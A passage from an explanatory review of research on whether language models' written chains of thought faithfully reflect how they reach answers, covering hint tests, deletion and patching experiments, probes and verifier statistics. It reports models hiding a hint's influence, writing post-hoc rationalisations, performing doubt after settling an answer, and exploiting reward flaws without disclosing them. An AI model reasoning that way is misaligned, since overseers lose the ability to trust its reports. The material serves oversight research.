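
The gap for the professor hint arises because the keyword rules accept any chain that refers to what the professor believes, while Claude had to decide whether the chain relies on the hint. A chain that mentions the professor and then defends the same option on other grounds could pass the rules but fail Claude's check. Grading choices like this can change the result more than the choice of model does. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the earlier figure, and he suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may all have contributed.

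Which text the overseer reads also matters. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6 percent mentioned it in the final answer shown to the user.

A low acknowledgement rate is good evidence that chains are incomplete, but a model that gives two options almost equal probability may switch between them for a reason unrelated to the hint. The test would then penalise its chain for omitting a hint that had no effect. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate doesn't show whether the other steps had any effect, or whether the chain left out some different influence.

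*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Suppose a hint leads the model to consider option C first, and the model then settles on an answer by writing out a calculation. The calculation affected the answer, even though the chain omits the hint's influence. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That reply is convincing for oversight, because the omitted influence may be the one that matters, but it doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer.

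### Deleting steps and the redundancy objection

Deletion tests examine the written steps directly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence of a chain at a time and check whether the answer changes. They call the share of removals that change it *necessity*. They also show the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that still yield the original answer *sufficiency*. Their overall score is high only if steps are needed and none is enough by itself:

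$$\text{score}=\text{necessity}\times(1-\text{sufficiency})$$

The test needs no access to a model's internals, so Basu and Chakraborty could run it on 16 commercial and open models. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, necessity was 8.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but 87.5 percent for o4-mini and 92.5 percent for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Basu and Chakraborty describe the chains of most general-purpose models as decorative and those of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as genuine reasoning.

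However, a model can use a step that it doesn't need. Suppose a model works out Mia's change using only its own chain. If someone then deletes step 1, step 3 still reads "12 + 5 = 17" and supplies the 12. Without step 3, step 4 still contains the 17. Without step 4, the model can subtract 17 from 20 again. The answer doesn't depend on step 2. No single deletion changes the answer, so necessity is zero, and step 4 is sufficient because it contains the answer. These scores would classify the chain as decoration even though it is perfectly faithful.

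A network can also have more than one internal route to an answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't stop a model from answering that the square root of 144 is 12. The model may have memorised the fact, and it may also be able to calculate it. Researchers have found that when they block one route, another sometimes takes over, which they call the Hydra effect. Barez and colleagues count the deleted step as causally irrelevant. But the model may have used the step the first time and switched to a backup only after the deletion, so the test shows only that the model can reach the answer without the step.

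One case in Basu and Chakraborty's own data supports the objection. On GSM8K, writing a chain raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 3.6 percent of the time. They call this "scaffolding", meaning that the structure helps but the particular steps are interchangeable. But a chain that repeats the same figures across steps would also produce these results.

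Their high scores should also be read with caution. On film reviews labeled either positive or negative, o4-mini recovered its original answer from a single step only 1.6 percent of the time, while guessing would recover it about half the time. A likely explanation is that the model often gave no usable answer when shown a single step and the test counted this as a changed answer, which would also inflate the necessity scores.

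Deleting a step can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the step's content. The shortened chain may be text that the model would never have written, and Barez and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour may then become unpredictable even if the missing step was unimportant. Some researchers avoid this by having the model rewrite the chain from a chosen point many times. Whether or not the answer changes, deletion alone doesn't prove whether the model used the step's content.

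### Editing the text and patching activations

Replacing a step's content, as with the 12 in Mia's chain, tests whether a model relies on the step more precisely than deleting it does. If the model relies on the step, the replacement should lead to one predictable answer. A model that is merely disrupted by the edit might give any answer, so it would seldom give the predicted one.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this kind of text edit with a similar change inside the model. Their method, activation patching, alters a model's activations, the numbers that represent each piece of text at each layer of the network. They used lookup problems with invented names, so that the model could not know the answers from training. Suppose a prompt includes these facts:

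- The keeper of Blim is Torv.
- The neighbour of Torv is Grunk.
- The neighbour of Sarn is Dorp.

The question asks for the neighbour of the keeper of Blim. The model should write "Torv" as step 1 and "Grunk" as step 2. The test of step 1 then runs as follows:

1. The researchers change one fact in a copy of the prompt, so that the keeper of Blim is Sarn. The model now writes "Sarn" as step 1, and they save its activations at that word.
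2. They return to the original prompt and chain. At the word "Torv", they replace the activations in one layer with the saved ones. The text still reads "Torv".
3. The model continues from there. If it answers "Dorp", the content of step 1 has carried through to the answer.

The real problems needed two to six lookups, and the researchers tested each step in turn. They kept only runs in which the model had first answered correctly and in the right format. This left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters.

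Patching layer 8 of the model's 36 layers changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9 percent of 851 trials. Patching the same activations into a random place outside the step produced the predicted answer in about 11 percent, and patching after the model had already answered never did. The effect disappeared by layer 20, which suggests that the model reads the content of earlier steps from its lower and middle layers.

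Editing the text instead of the activations gave the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two tests trial by trial and found that 111 of the 851 trials changed only under text editing and 14 only under activation patching, a difference of 97 trials, or 11.4 percent. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and recommend treating its results as an upper bound.

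A good argument for that conclusion is that, after a text edit, the model may follow a chain that says "Sarn" even if it had not relied on "Torv" in the original run. But patching can miss real dependence, because a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where it can still affect later words. The researchers also cut the patch short when the two names took up different numbers of tokens. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt and let the model write a new chain, the answer changed as predicted only 83 percent of the time. The paper puts the effect of patching a step at about 96 percent of that figure, although 76.9 is closer to 93 percent of 83. Either way, part of the gap between 76.9 and 88.2 may come from the limits of patching, and the true share could lie between the two.

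The gap was widest on the easiest problems, which took two lookups, and fell from 20.2 points there to 6.6 points on problems that took six. The patching result stayed between 75 and 79 percent throughout, so the gap must have narrowed because text editing worked less often on longer problems.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Patching changed its answer as predicted in 54.8 percent of trials, and text editing did so in 67.6 percent. The patching rate fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six, and the model solved only 120 of the 250 problems in usable form. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane see a link between capability and faithfulness, but acknowledge that two models from one family can't establish a rule. Because the problems use invented names, the models also couldn't recall answers from training, which is one of the main ways a chain can be unfaithful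 on ordinary questions. The 76.9 percent figure therefore applies to small models on synthetic lookups, and rates on mathematics or medicine could be quite different.

### Answers settled before the chain ends

A model may also reach its answer early and keep writing as though it were still undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by stopping their chains at many points and predicting the final answer in three ways:

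- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicts which option the model will choose.
- Forced answering cuts the chain short and makes the model choose at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the chain so far and either names the answer it points to or says that there is not yet enough to tell.

If the probe and forced answering can predict the answer much earlier than the monitor can, the model has information about its answer that the text doesn't yet reveal. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that often need only recall, this happened from the start of the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the chain went on.

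Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap varied much less between the benchmarks, from 0.435 on MMLU to 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap would be zero if the probe were more accurate than the monitor by a constant amount, so a gap of 0.012 doesn't show that the chain contained everything the probe could detect.

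On one MMLU question, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90 percent from the first reasoning step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's estimate hardly changed.

In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that. These chains contained fewer signs of doubt. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations made up 2.0 percent of their steps, compared with 4.5 percent in the other chains. The researchers infer that expressions of doubt are mostly genuine, but the rate in the confident chains is almost half the rate in the others, which is too high to rule out that some are only for show. The researchers also looked for a link in time between these moments and shifts in the probe's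 reading. Which came first varied by model and dataset, and the results changed with the length of text they compared.

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but it can't show that the model has stopped weighing alternatives or that the remaining steps will have no effect. In another of DeepSeek-R1's chains, the question was what a line of Python 3 code would output. The probe's top prediction was the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model considered the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions, and both the chain's answer and the probe's prediction changed.

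## What a passed check implies about the answer and about its cause

Suppose every step of Mia's chain passes and the answer is 3 dollars. How strongly the pass supports that answer depends on logic and on how often the verifier makes mistakes. The pass is much weaker evidence that the chain produced the answer, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

### Why valid steps lead to a true answer

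If the starting premises are true and every step is valid, the answer must be true. The proof is by induction on the steps in the order of the text, where each step rests only on starting premises or earlier steps. The first step is true because it follows from the starting premises alone, and each later step is true if all the steps before it are.

1. The first step can rest only on starting premises. They are true and the step is valid, so the step is true.
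2. Suppose all the steps before step *k* are true. The premises of step *k* are starting premises or earlier steps, so they are true too. Step *k* is valid, so it is also true.
3. Applying point 2 to the second step, then the third, and so on eventually reaches the last step, which gives the answer.

In Mia's chain, the 12 is correct because it follows from the question. The 17 is correct because it follows from the 12 and the notebook's price, which are both correct, and the 3 is correct because it follows from the 17 and the value of the 20-dollar note, which are also correct.

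The proof works only if the graph has no cycles. Suppose one step in a chain concludes that Mia's change is 5 dollars because she spent 15, and another concludes that she spent 15 because her change is 5. Each claim follows from the other and the 20-dollar note, but both are false. The proof doesn't depend on off-path steps such as the remark about the notebook, so a grader who rejects a chain for any bad step is stricter than the proof requires.

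In practice, any of these problems can make the answer wrong:

- **A misread question.** The model gets a price wrong, for example. A verifier that sees only the model's own summary of the problem can't notice the mistake.
- **A missing premise.** The problem also mentions a dollar of tax, which the chain ignores. The sums 12 + 5 = 17 and 20 − 17 = 3 are still correct, and a verifier that treats the 17 as the full bill will accept both, but Mia's change is 2 dollars.
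- **A verifier mistake.** The verifier accepts 4 × 3 = 14, and all the later steps follow from it.

A logic solver makes the last kind of mistake much less likely, but it can receive a bad translation of the step.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Because verifiers make mistakes, a pass can make it more likely that a chain is flawless but can't guarantee it. Suppose that chains have 10 steps, that 60 percent of them are flawless, and that each of the rest has exactly one native error. The verifier accepts 95 percent of correct steps and catches 75 percent of native errors. Steps that only inherit the error count as correct, because the verifier judges each step against its premises. These figures are invented, although Llama 3.1 70B caught about 75 percent of native errors in Mukherjee and colleagues' grade-school chains with wrong answers.

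Assume for now that the verifier's verdicts on different steps are independent. A flawless chain passes if the verifier accepts all ten steps. A flawed chain passes if it accepts the nine good steps and misses the error:

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60\qquad\qquad 0.95^{9}\times 0.25\approx 0.16$$

Out of 1,000 chains, we would expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 359 | 241 | 600 |
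| One native error | 63 | 337 | 400 |
| Total | 422 | 578 | 1,000 |

Of the 422 chains that pass, 359 are flawless. A pass raises the probability that a chain is flawless from 60 to 85 percent, and a failure lowers it to 42 percent. The probability of a right answer after a pass is a little higher than 85 percent, because some flawed chains also reach the right answer.

In this example, the length of the chain doesn't affect how much a pass raises the odds that the chain is flawless. A flawed chain differs from a flawless one in only one step, and the other steps cancel out in the comparison, so a flawless chain of any length is 0.95 ÷ 0.25 = 3.8 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Longer chains do pass less often. With 50 steps, the verifier would accept only about 8 percent of flawless chains. Longer chains also give the model more chances to make a mistake, so fewer than 60 percent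 would probably be flawless.

The assumption of independence favors the verifier. The verifier might accept steps more readily in some chains than in others, and miss the error only in chains where it also accepts every other step. In that worst case, 25 percent of flawed chains would pass instead of 16 percent, and a pass would raise the probability to 78 percent instead of 85. The assumption matters even more if we run the same verifier twice. If the verdicts were independent, two passes would raise the probability to 96 percent. But a verifier that misread a step once may well misread it again, and then the second pass adds little evidence.

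### A proof is good however someone found it

A proof assistant such as Lean makes mistakes about individual steps far less likely, and it can check a proof without any information about how it was found. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented new results from an unreleased model. The results came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs, but it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the families. It did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, which cites Scientific American.

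Anyone can run Lean on one of the formalised proofs and confirm that the theorem, as stated in Lean, is true. The check gives the same result whether the model found the argument through a long search, adapted it from a paper in its training data or guessed it. The person or program that writes the Lean proof need not be the one that found the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier release in August 2026, for which the model generated the mathematical arguments and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

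The families in the October release can also include alternative proofs. Lean could certify two proofs of the same theorem even if the model had found the result through only one of them.

None of this helps with the manuscripts without a Lean version. OpenAI acknowledges that these could contain errors, and mathematicians have yet to confirm many of the results. But where a Lean proof exists and its statement matches the theorem, readers don't need to trust the model to accept the result.

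### From a valid chain to its cause

If a proof is equally good however someone found it, its quality can't show how they found it. The same is true of Mia's chain. Yet after reading four valid steps that end in 3, it is easy to conclude that the model got the 3 from them. The inference goes like this:

- Every step is valid, and the last one gives the answer.
- Therefore, the chain produced the answer.

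The conclusion doesn't follow without two more premises:

- **The model used the stated premises.** When it wrote the 3, it worked from the 17 in step 3 and the 20 in the question.
- **No other route sufficed.** The model would not have reached 3 by recalling the problem, calculating the answer in a single pass or copying it from somewhere.

If the model didn't use the stated premises, the chain may be a *post-hoc rationalisation*, meaning reasoning written to support an answer the model had already chosen. In their instructions to model judges, Shen and colleagues list this as a form of unfaithfulness. If the model did use the premises but had another way to reach 3, the chain contributed to the answer but wasn't necessary. Someone who wants to know what the model did might still call the chain faithful, but an overseer who wants to know what would change the answer learns less from it.

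Both premises are about the model, so we can't establish them by checking that 3 follows from 20 and 17. The model could plausibly have taken another route. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that probes of a model's activations found signs of its biases before it had written any reasoning.

### A prompt that leaks the answer

Suppose someone copies Mia's problem into a prompt and accidentally includes the line "Answer key: 3". One model ignores the key and works through the problem, while another copies the 3 and writes steps that lead to it. Both write the same four steps and answer 3.

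Let *V*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that a verifier accepts chain *c* as a response to prompt *x*. Both models received the same prompt and wrote the same chain, so the verifier must be equally likely to accept either one:

$$x_1=x_2\ \text{ and }\ c_1=c_2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(x_1,c_1)=V(x_2,c_2)$$

This is true whether the verifier is a prompted model, a trained scorer, Lean or a panel of mathematicians. A better verifier would find more bad steps in other chains, but this chain has none. A careful reader who saw the answer key might become suspicious, but would have to suspect both models equally.

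Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested a similar kind of leak. They took 100 personal stories from the Scruples dataset, chosen because readers largely agreed that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting that the author was not. Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, gave the suggested answer 37 percent of the time without the cue and 95 percent with it.

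The researchers then measured how much each step of the reasoning changed the likely answer. They cut the chain after every step and had the model continue from there 50 times. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that a continuation from the end of step *t* reaches the chain's original answer. The step's *advantage* is the change it makes to that probability:

$$A_t=p_t-p_{t-1}$$

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be reasonably confident that its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1. The share of chains with at least one consequential step was 58 percent without the cue and 15 percent with it. The drop also appeared when they left out the stories on which the model's answer already matched the cue.

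The cue evidently made the answer nearly certain before the model wrote anything. A step can be necessary and still have no advantage, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignored its steps. For example, a model that always solves Mia's problem by working through it would answer 3 in nearly every continuation, so none of its steps would count as consequential. Du and colleagues make the same point about a strong model that evaluates a logical expression.

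Changing the leak would help separate the two models. With "Answer key: 4" in the prompt, the model that works through the problem should still answer 3, while the model that copies should answer 4. But a single rerun isn't enough, because language models choose words partly at random, so an answer can change by chance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out that two runs with identical chains could receive opposite labels if removing the cue happened to change the answer in one but not the other. Such tests show how often a cue influences a model's answers, but they can't reliably show whether it influenced a particular answer.

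### When a pass can still count as evidence

The leak example shows that used and unused chains can be identical, but it doesn't show that they usually are. A model that copies its answer might skip steps, mention the key or write sums that give a different answer. If unused chains fail more often than used ones, a pass is evidence that the model used its chain.

Suppose half the reasoning chains on some set of problems produced their answers. If 60 percent of those chains pass and 30 percent of the others do, a pass raises the probability that a chain produced its answer from 50 to 67 percent. If both kinds pass equally often, the probability stays at 50 percent. On a problem as easy as Mia's, a capable model will write valid steps whether or not they produced its answer, so a pass barely changes the probability.

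This argument is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. If the model almost never gets the answer when it has to respond at once, recall or calculation in a single pass probably doesn't explain its success, and a valid chain that leads to the right answer probably played some part. Du and colleagues' results fit this, since chains for hard competition problems almost always had a consequential step, while chains for easier problems had one less often.

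Most of the support for the claim that the written reasoning led to the answer comes from an experiment showing that the model needs to write to reach it. A passed check adds some support because it makes it less likely that the text helped only by giving the model more room to compute, but it can't rule that out. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

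A chain can also be necessary and still omit something that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues tested this on tasks that included diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. They counted a chain as necessary if the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time when it had to answer at once. They then deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model was right across 1,000 chains. Let *p* be the share of right answers with the fact and *q* the share without it. A lower bound on the share of right answers that the fact influenced is:

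$$R=\frac{p-q}{p}$$

If deleting the patient's sex lowered the share of right answers from 50 to 40 percent, the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the right answers. The true fraction could be higher, because that fact may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached from other evidence.

The researchers kept only cases in which deleting the fact lowered the share of right answers by more than 8 percentage points. In those cases, with Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of right answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The chains almost never used either fact in the reasoning. The model could hardly ever reach those answers without writing out a chain, so these chains can't be rationalisations of answers it already had.

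The influence seems to have worked mainly through the chain. For one of the diagnoses, the researchers took chains written without the fact and found the point where the model settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the chain unchanged and made the model answer. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. The facts must therefore have changed what the model wrote, even though it didn't mention their role. A verifier that tests the written steps won't reject a chain for leaving out an influence.

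This is good evidence against treating a necessary chain as complete, but it comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and an influence above the 8-point threshold may still change only close decisions. Bürger and colleagues expect chains to reveal more when a model has to devote many consecutive computation steps mainly to the influence. They cite earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which probably met this condition, in which monitors that read the chain performed almost perfectly.

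Even for the steps a chain does contain, the text is weak evidence of which ones mattered. One of Du and colleagues' geometry chains contains two similar remarks about a possible error. The first, that the problem might have been set up incorrectly, had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. After the second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

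Du and colleagues trained judges to find such steps from the text of mathematics chains, then looked at the 0.5 percent of steps that each judge rated most important. Of these steps, 55 to 60 percent were consequential in chains with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16 percent were in chains with right answers, where a perfect judge would have scored about 72 percent with the same noisy measurements. Chains with right answers are the most likely to pass a check, so the text is least informative in the cases where people would most want to rely on it.

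A correct answer also doesn't show that the stated reasoning produced it, since Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between correctness and their measure of unfaithfulness. Passing a check can be evidence about what caused the answer, but only an experiment on the same model with similar problems can show how strong that evidence is.

### Using the check as a reward

Training can weaken even that evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to write text that a reward model scores highly. Pan, Liang and Lin's (2026) survey of work up to April 2025, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, points out that reward models receive only the generated text. They therefore can't distinguish genuine reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation.

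Suppose we reward a model for valid steps while the answer key is in the prompt. A model that copies the answer and learns to write correct sums around it gets the same reward as one that learns to do the sums. Before training, the copying model's chains might have failed the check more often than the other model's. Afterwards they might pass just as often, and a pass would no longer be evidence that the model used its chain to reach the answer.

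Pan and colleagues distinguish this problem from flaws in reward models that better design can in principle correct, such as a preference for long answers. They think faithfulness probably requires rewards based on more than text, for example on evidence from the model's internal states. Ferreira and colleagues, whom they cite, found that reward models gave high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations. Ferreira's team reduced the problem by giving the reward model information about what had influenced the answer inside the model that produced it.

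Rewarding only the final answer removes the pressure to write impressive steps, but it doesn't make chains of thought faithful. According to the survey, models trained this way can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward more often without becoming more likely to mention it.

### When the answer doesn't follow from the chain

A mismatch between a chain and its answer can reveal more about the cause than a pass does. If Mia's chain ends with "20 − 17 = 3" and the model then answers 4, the stated steps can't be the whole explanation for the 4. But not every failed check is a mismatch of this kind:

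| Results in the steps | Answer | Does the answer follow from the last step? | Likely source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 17, 3 | 3 | Yes | The steps, or another route to 3 |
| 14, 19, 1 | 1 | Yes, although step 1 is wrong | The steps, since another route would probably have led to 3 |
| 12, 17, 3 | 4 | No | Something besides the stated steps, such as a leaked 4 |

The chain that starts with 4 × 3 = 14 fails the check, but it is better evidence than the flawless chain that the model used the steps it wrote. An answer of exactly 1 dollar is hard to explain unless the model worked from the 14. A failed step is therefore evidence against the chain having produced the answer only if the answer, or a later step, doesn't follow from the steps before it.

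Du and colleagues found signs that such departures happen. In wrong responses from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, steps that stated the final answer were consequential more often than any other type of step. The researchers suggest that the model often produced its wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it.

Even a clear mismatch has other possible explanations. The model may have miscopied its last line, or corrected a step without writing the correction down. It may have used most of the chain and gone wrong only at the end. If the answer is a judgement rather than a number, the verifier may be wrong to mark it as not following from the chain.

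A model that copies an answer won't always leave a mismatch either. With "Answer key: 4" in the prompt, it could take the notebook's price to be 4 dollars and write correct sums that end in 4. Comparing the chain with the question would show that the price is wrong, but not whether the model misread the problem or chose the price to fit the answer.

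## Whether stated support matches what the model depends on

A premise graph shows which earlier steps a reader thinks each step needs, but the model's input contains more than those steps. When the model writes step 4 of Mia's chain, "20 − 17 = 3", its input also includes step 1 and the remark about the notebook, and any of this text might affect what it writes. Researchers can look for such effects by changing the input and recording how the model's predictions or answers change.

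### Dependence outside the stated premises

Liu and colleagues, who record premises in a directed hypergraph, use the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token in a step, they collect these probabilities three times: with the question and all earlier steps, with the question and only the step's premises, and with the question alone. If the model uses only the premises, adding the other earlier steps should not change the probabilities.

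They measure the differences with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. For the tokens *t* of a step:

$$D_1=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_t^{\text{all}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{premises}}\right)\qquad D_2=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_t^{\text{premises}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{question}}\right)$$

*D*₁ is the dependence on earlier steps outside the premises, and *D*₂ is the dependence on the premises. Unfaithfulness is the first as a share of the total:

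$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}$$

Summing over all the steps and the answer scores the whole chain, and summing over only the answer's tokens scores the answer.

Take the answer to Mia's problem, whose only premise is step 4. Suppose the model gives the answer 3 these (invented) probabilities:

| What the model sees | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|
| The question and all four steps | 0.99 |
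| The question and step 4 | 0.90 |
| The question alone | 0.50 |

If we treat every other answer as a single alternative, the two amounts are:

$$D_1=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.90}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.10}\approx 0.071$$

$$D_2=0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.50}+0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.50}\approx 0.368$$

Unfaithfulness is 0.071 ÷ 0.439, or about 16 percent.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B had to find the area enclosed by the curve *x*² + *y*² − 7 = 2*y* − 8*x* + 1. It rearranged the equation, completed the square, found the radius and gave the area as 25π, with each step based only on the one before. *D*₁ was 6.54 and *D*₂ was 133, so unfaithfulness was 4.7 percent. The researchers then added a note that an expert had confirmed 25π and told the model not to mention it. The model again wrote four valid steps with the same graph, so both chains would have passed a check of the steps. But the chain's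 unfaithfulness score rose to 17.2 percent, and the score at the answer rose from almost zero to 12.5 percent.

### What the score leaves uncertain

The graph comes from a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have misread the chain. Replacing it with GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 3.8 Flash changed little. Agreement on the arrows between any two of the three models was at least 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average score for the same MATH chains stayed between 19 and 21 percent. However, the three models received the same instructions, so they may make the same mistakes.

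The model's predictions, and therefore the score, can also change for reasons unrelated to its reasoning. Seeing steps 1 and 2 might help a model guess that step 4 will say "Mia gets back" rather than "the change is". This would count as dependence outside the premises, because the researchers exclude only fixed labels such as "Step 1" from scoring. A model would also score lower if it relied on a valid set of premises different from the one in the graph.

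Hiding steps is also hard to do properly. Researchers should in principle average over everything the missing steps might have contained, but they instead delete the steps and run the model on what remains, which may be text the model would never have written.

For these reasons, the score means little by itself. On MATH, it averaged about 18 percent when Qwen3-30B had to use numbered steps with fixed fields, and about 28 percent when the model chose its own layout. Comparing scores within one layout is more informative.

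### Hidden hints

Liu and colleagues tested whether the score rises when a model has help that it doesn't disclose. In one version, a private note told the model that an expert had confirmed its earlier answer. In another, the note gave an outline of its earlier solution. They expected the confirmed answer to raise the score at the answer, and the outline to raise it across the chain. Besides MATH, they used Omni-MATH-2, a harder set of mathematics problems, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. These are the average scores for Qwen3-30B, in percent:

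| Dataset | Answer, no hint | Answer, confirmed answer | Whole chain, no hint | Whole chain, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.5 | 7.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

The effect of the confirmed answer is fairly well supported. On MATH, the effect appeared again when GPT-6.1 Terra drew the graphs, and when the model chose its own layout, the confirmed answer doubled the score at the answer from 9.2 to 18.5 percent. The effect of the outline is less certain, because with GPT-6.1 Terra's graphs the rise on MATH shrank from 1.3 points to 0.2, which is less than the margin of error.

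A third note told the model that its earlier answer was definitely wrong, and the researchers looked at cases where the model then changed its answer. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, the margins of error are too wide to show an effect. For Ministral-3-8B on the Wikipedia questions, the score at the answer rose from 14.8 to 32.6 percent.

The reason the score rises is less clear. The formula measures dependence on earlier steps, and a hint in the prompt isn't an earlier step. But a hint can make the answer easy to predict without any steps, which shrinks *D*₂. Suppose a hint raises the probability of "3" given the question alone from 0.50 to 0.80 and changes nothing else in Mia's example. *D*₁ is still 0.071, but *D*₂ falls to 0.037, so the score rises from 16 to 66 percent. It rises because the model depends less on step 4, not because it depends more on steps outside the premises.

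If the researchers kept the hint in the prompt when computing the scores, as their definitions suggest, that could explain much of the rise. The score would still be a useful sign that the model depends less on its stated reasoning. But it would also rise on easy questions without any hint, because *D*₂ is small there too when the model can answer from the question alone.

### Unfaithfulness and correct answers

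If unfaithful reasoning usually led to mistakes, accuracy could serve as a rough test of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues checked this with Cliff's delta, which compares every incorrect answer with every correct one. It is the share of pairs in which the incorrect answer has the higher score, minus the share in which the correct answer does. Zero means no difference, and a positive value means that incorrect answers tend to be less faithful. For Qwen3-30B the results were:

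| Dataset | Score at the answer | Score for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.25 | −0.18 |

The associations are weak, and their signs differ between datasets. Within each dataset, the associations for the two scores have opposite signs. The largest value in the table, 0.25, means that an incorrect answer has the higher score in only about 63 percent of pairs. The pattern also differed for other models. On MATH, the value at the answer was 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

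Uncertainty was a better guide to unfaithfulness. Across all the models and datasets, models tended to be less sure of answers with higher unfaithfulness scores, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The way the measure works may explain part of this correlation. When a model is almost certain of its answer with or without the extra steps, its prediction hardly changes, so *D*₁ is close to zero. The correlation also weakened for steps further from the answer, and for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH it reversed, from 0.39 at the answer to −0.48 at steps four or more arrows away.

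### Training on correct answers

A common way to improve a model is to collect its solutions, discard those with wrong answers and train it on the rest. This rewards chains for where they end, whatever the model depended on to get there. Liu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness across the whole chain before and after one round of such training. All figures are percentages:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unfaithfulness before | Unfaithfulness after |
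|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 75.7 | 78.2 | 17.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH-2 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, MATH | 81.1 | 82.6 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 75.0 | 74.7 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 63.0 | 62.3 | 27.4 | 22.0 |

In the first row, the model became more accurate and less faithful by this measure. This rise in unfaithfulness appeared at all three learning rates the researchers tried. But three of the other rows barely changed, and in the last row unfaithfulness fell by more than 5 points while accuracy slipped slightly. The results show that better answers can come with less faithful chains, and that filtering by correctness doesn't reliably raise or lower faithfulness.

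The increase could also have a less worrying cause. Training a model on its own solutions may make their steps easier to predict from the question alone, which would lower *D*₂ and raise the score.

The researchers then tried to train for faithfulness directly. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each step from all the text before it. Their version gives a small weight to predicting the step from its premises alone:

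$$(1-\alpha)\log p(\text{chain}\mid\text{all earlier text})+\alpha\log p(\text{chain}\mid\text{stated premises})$$

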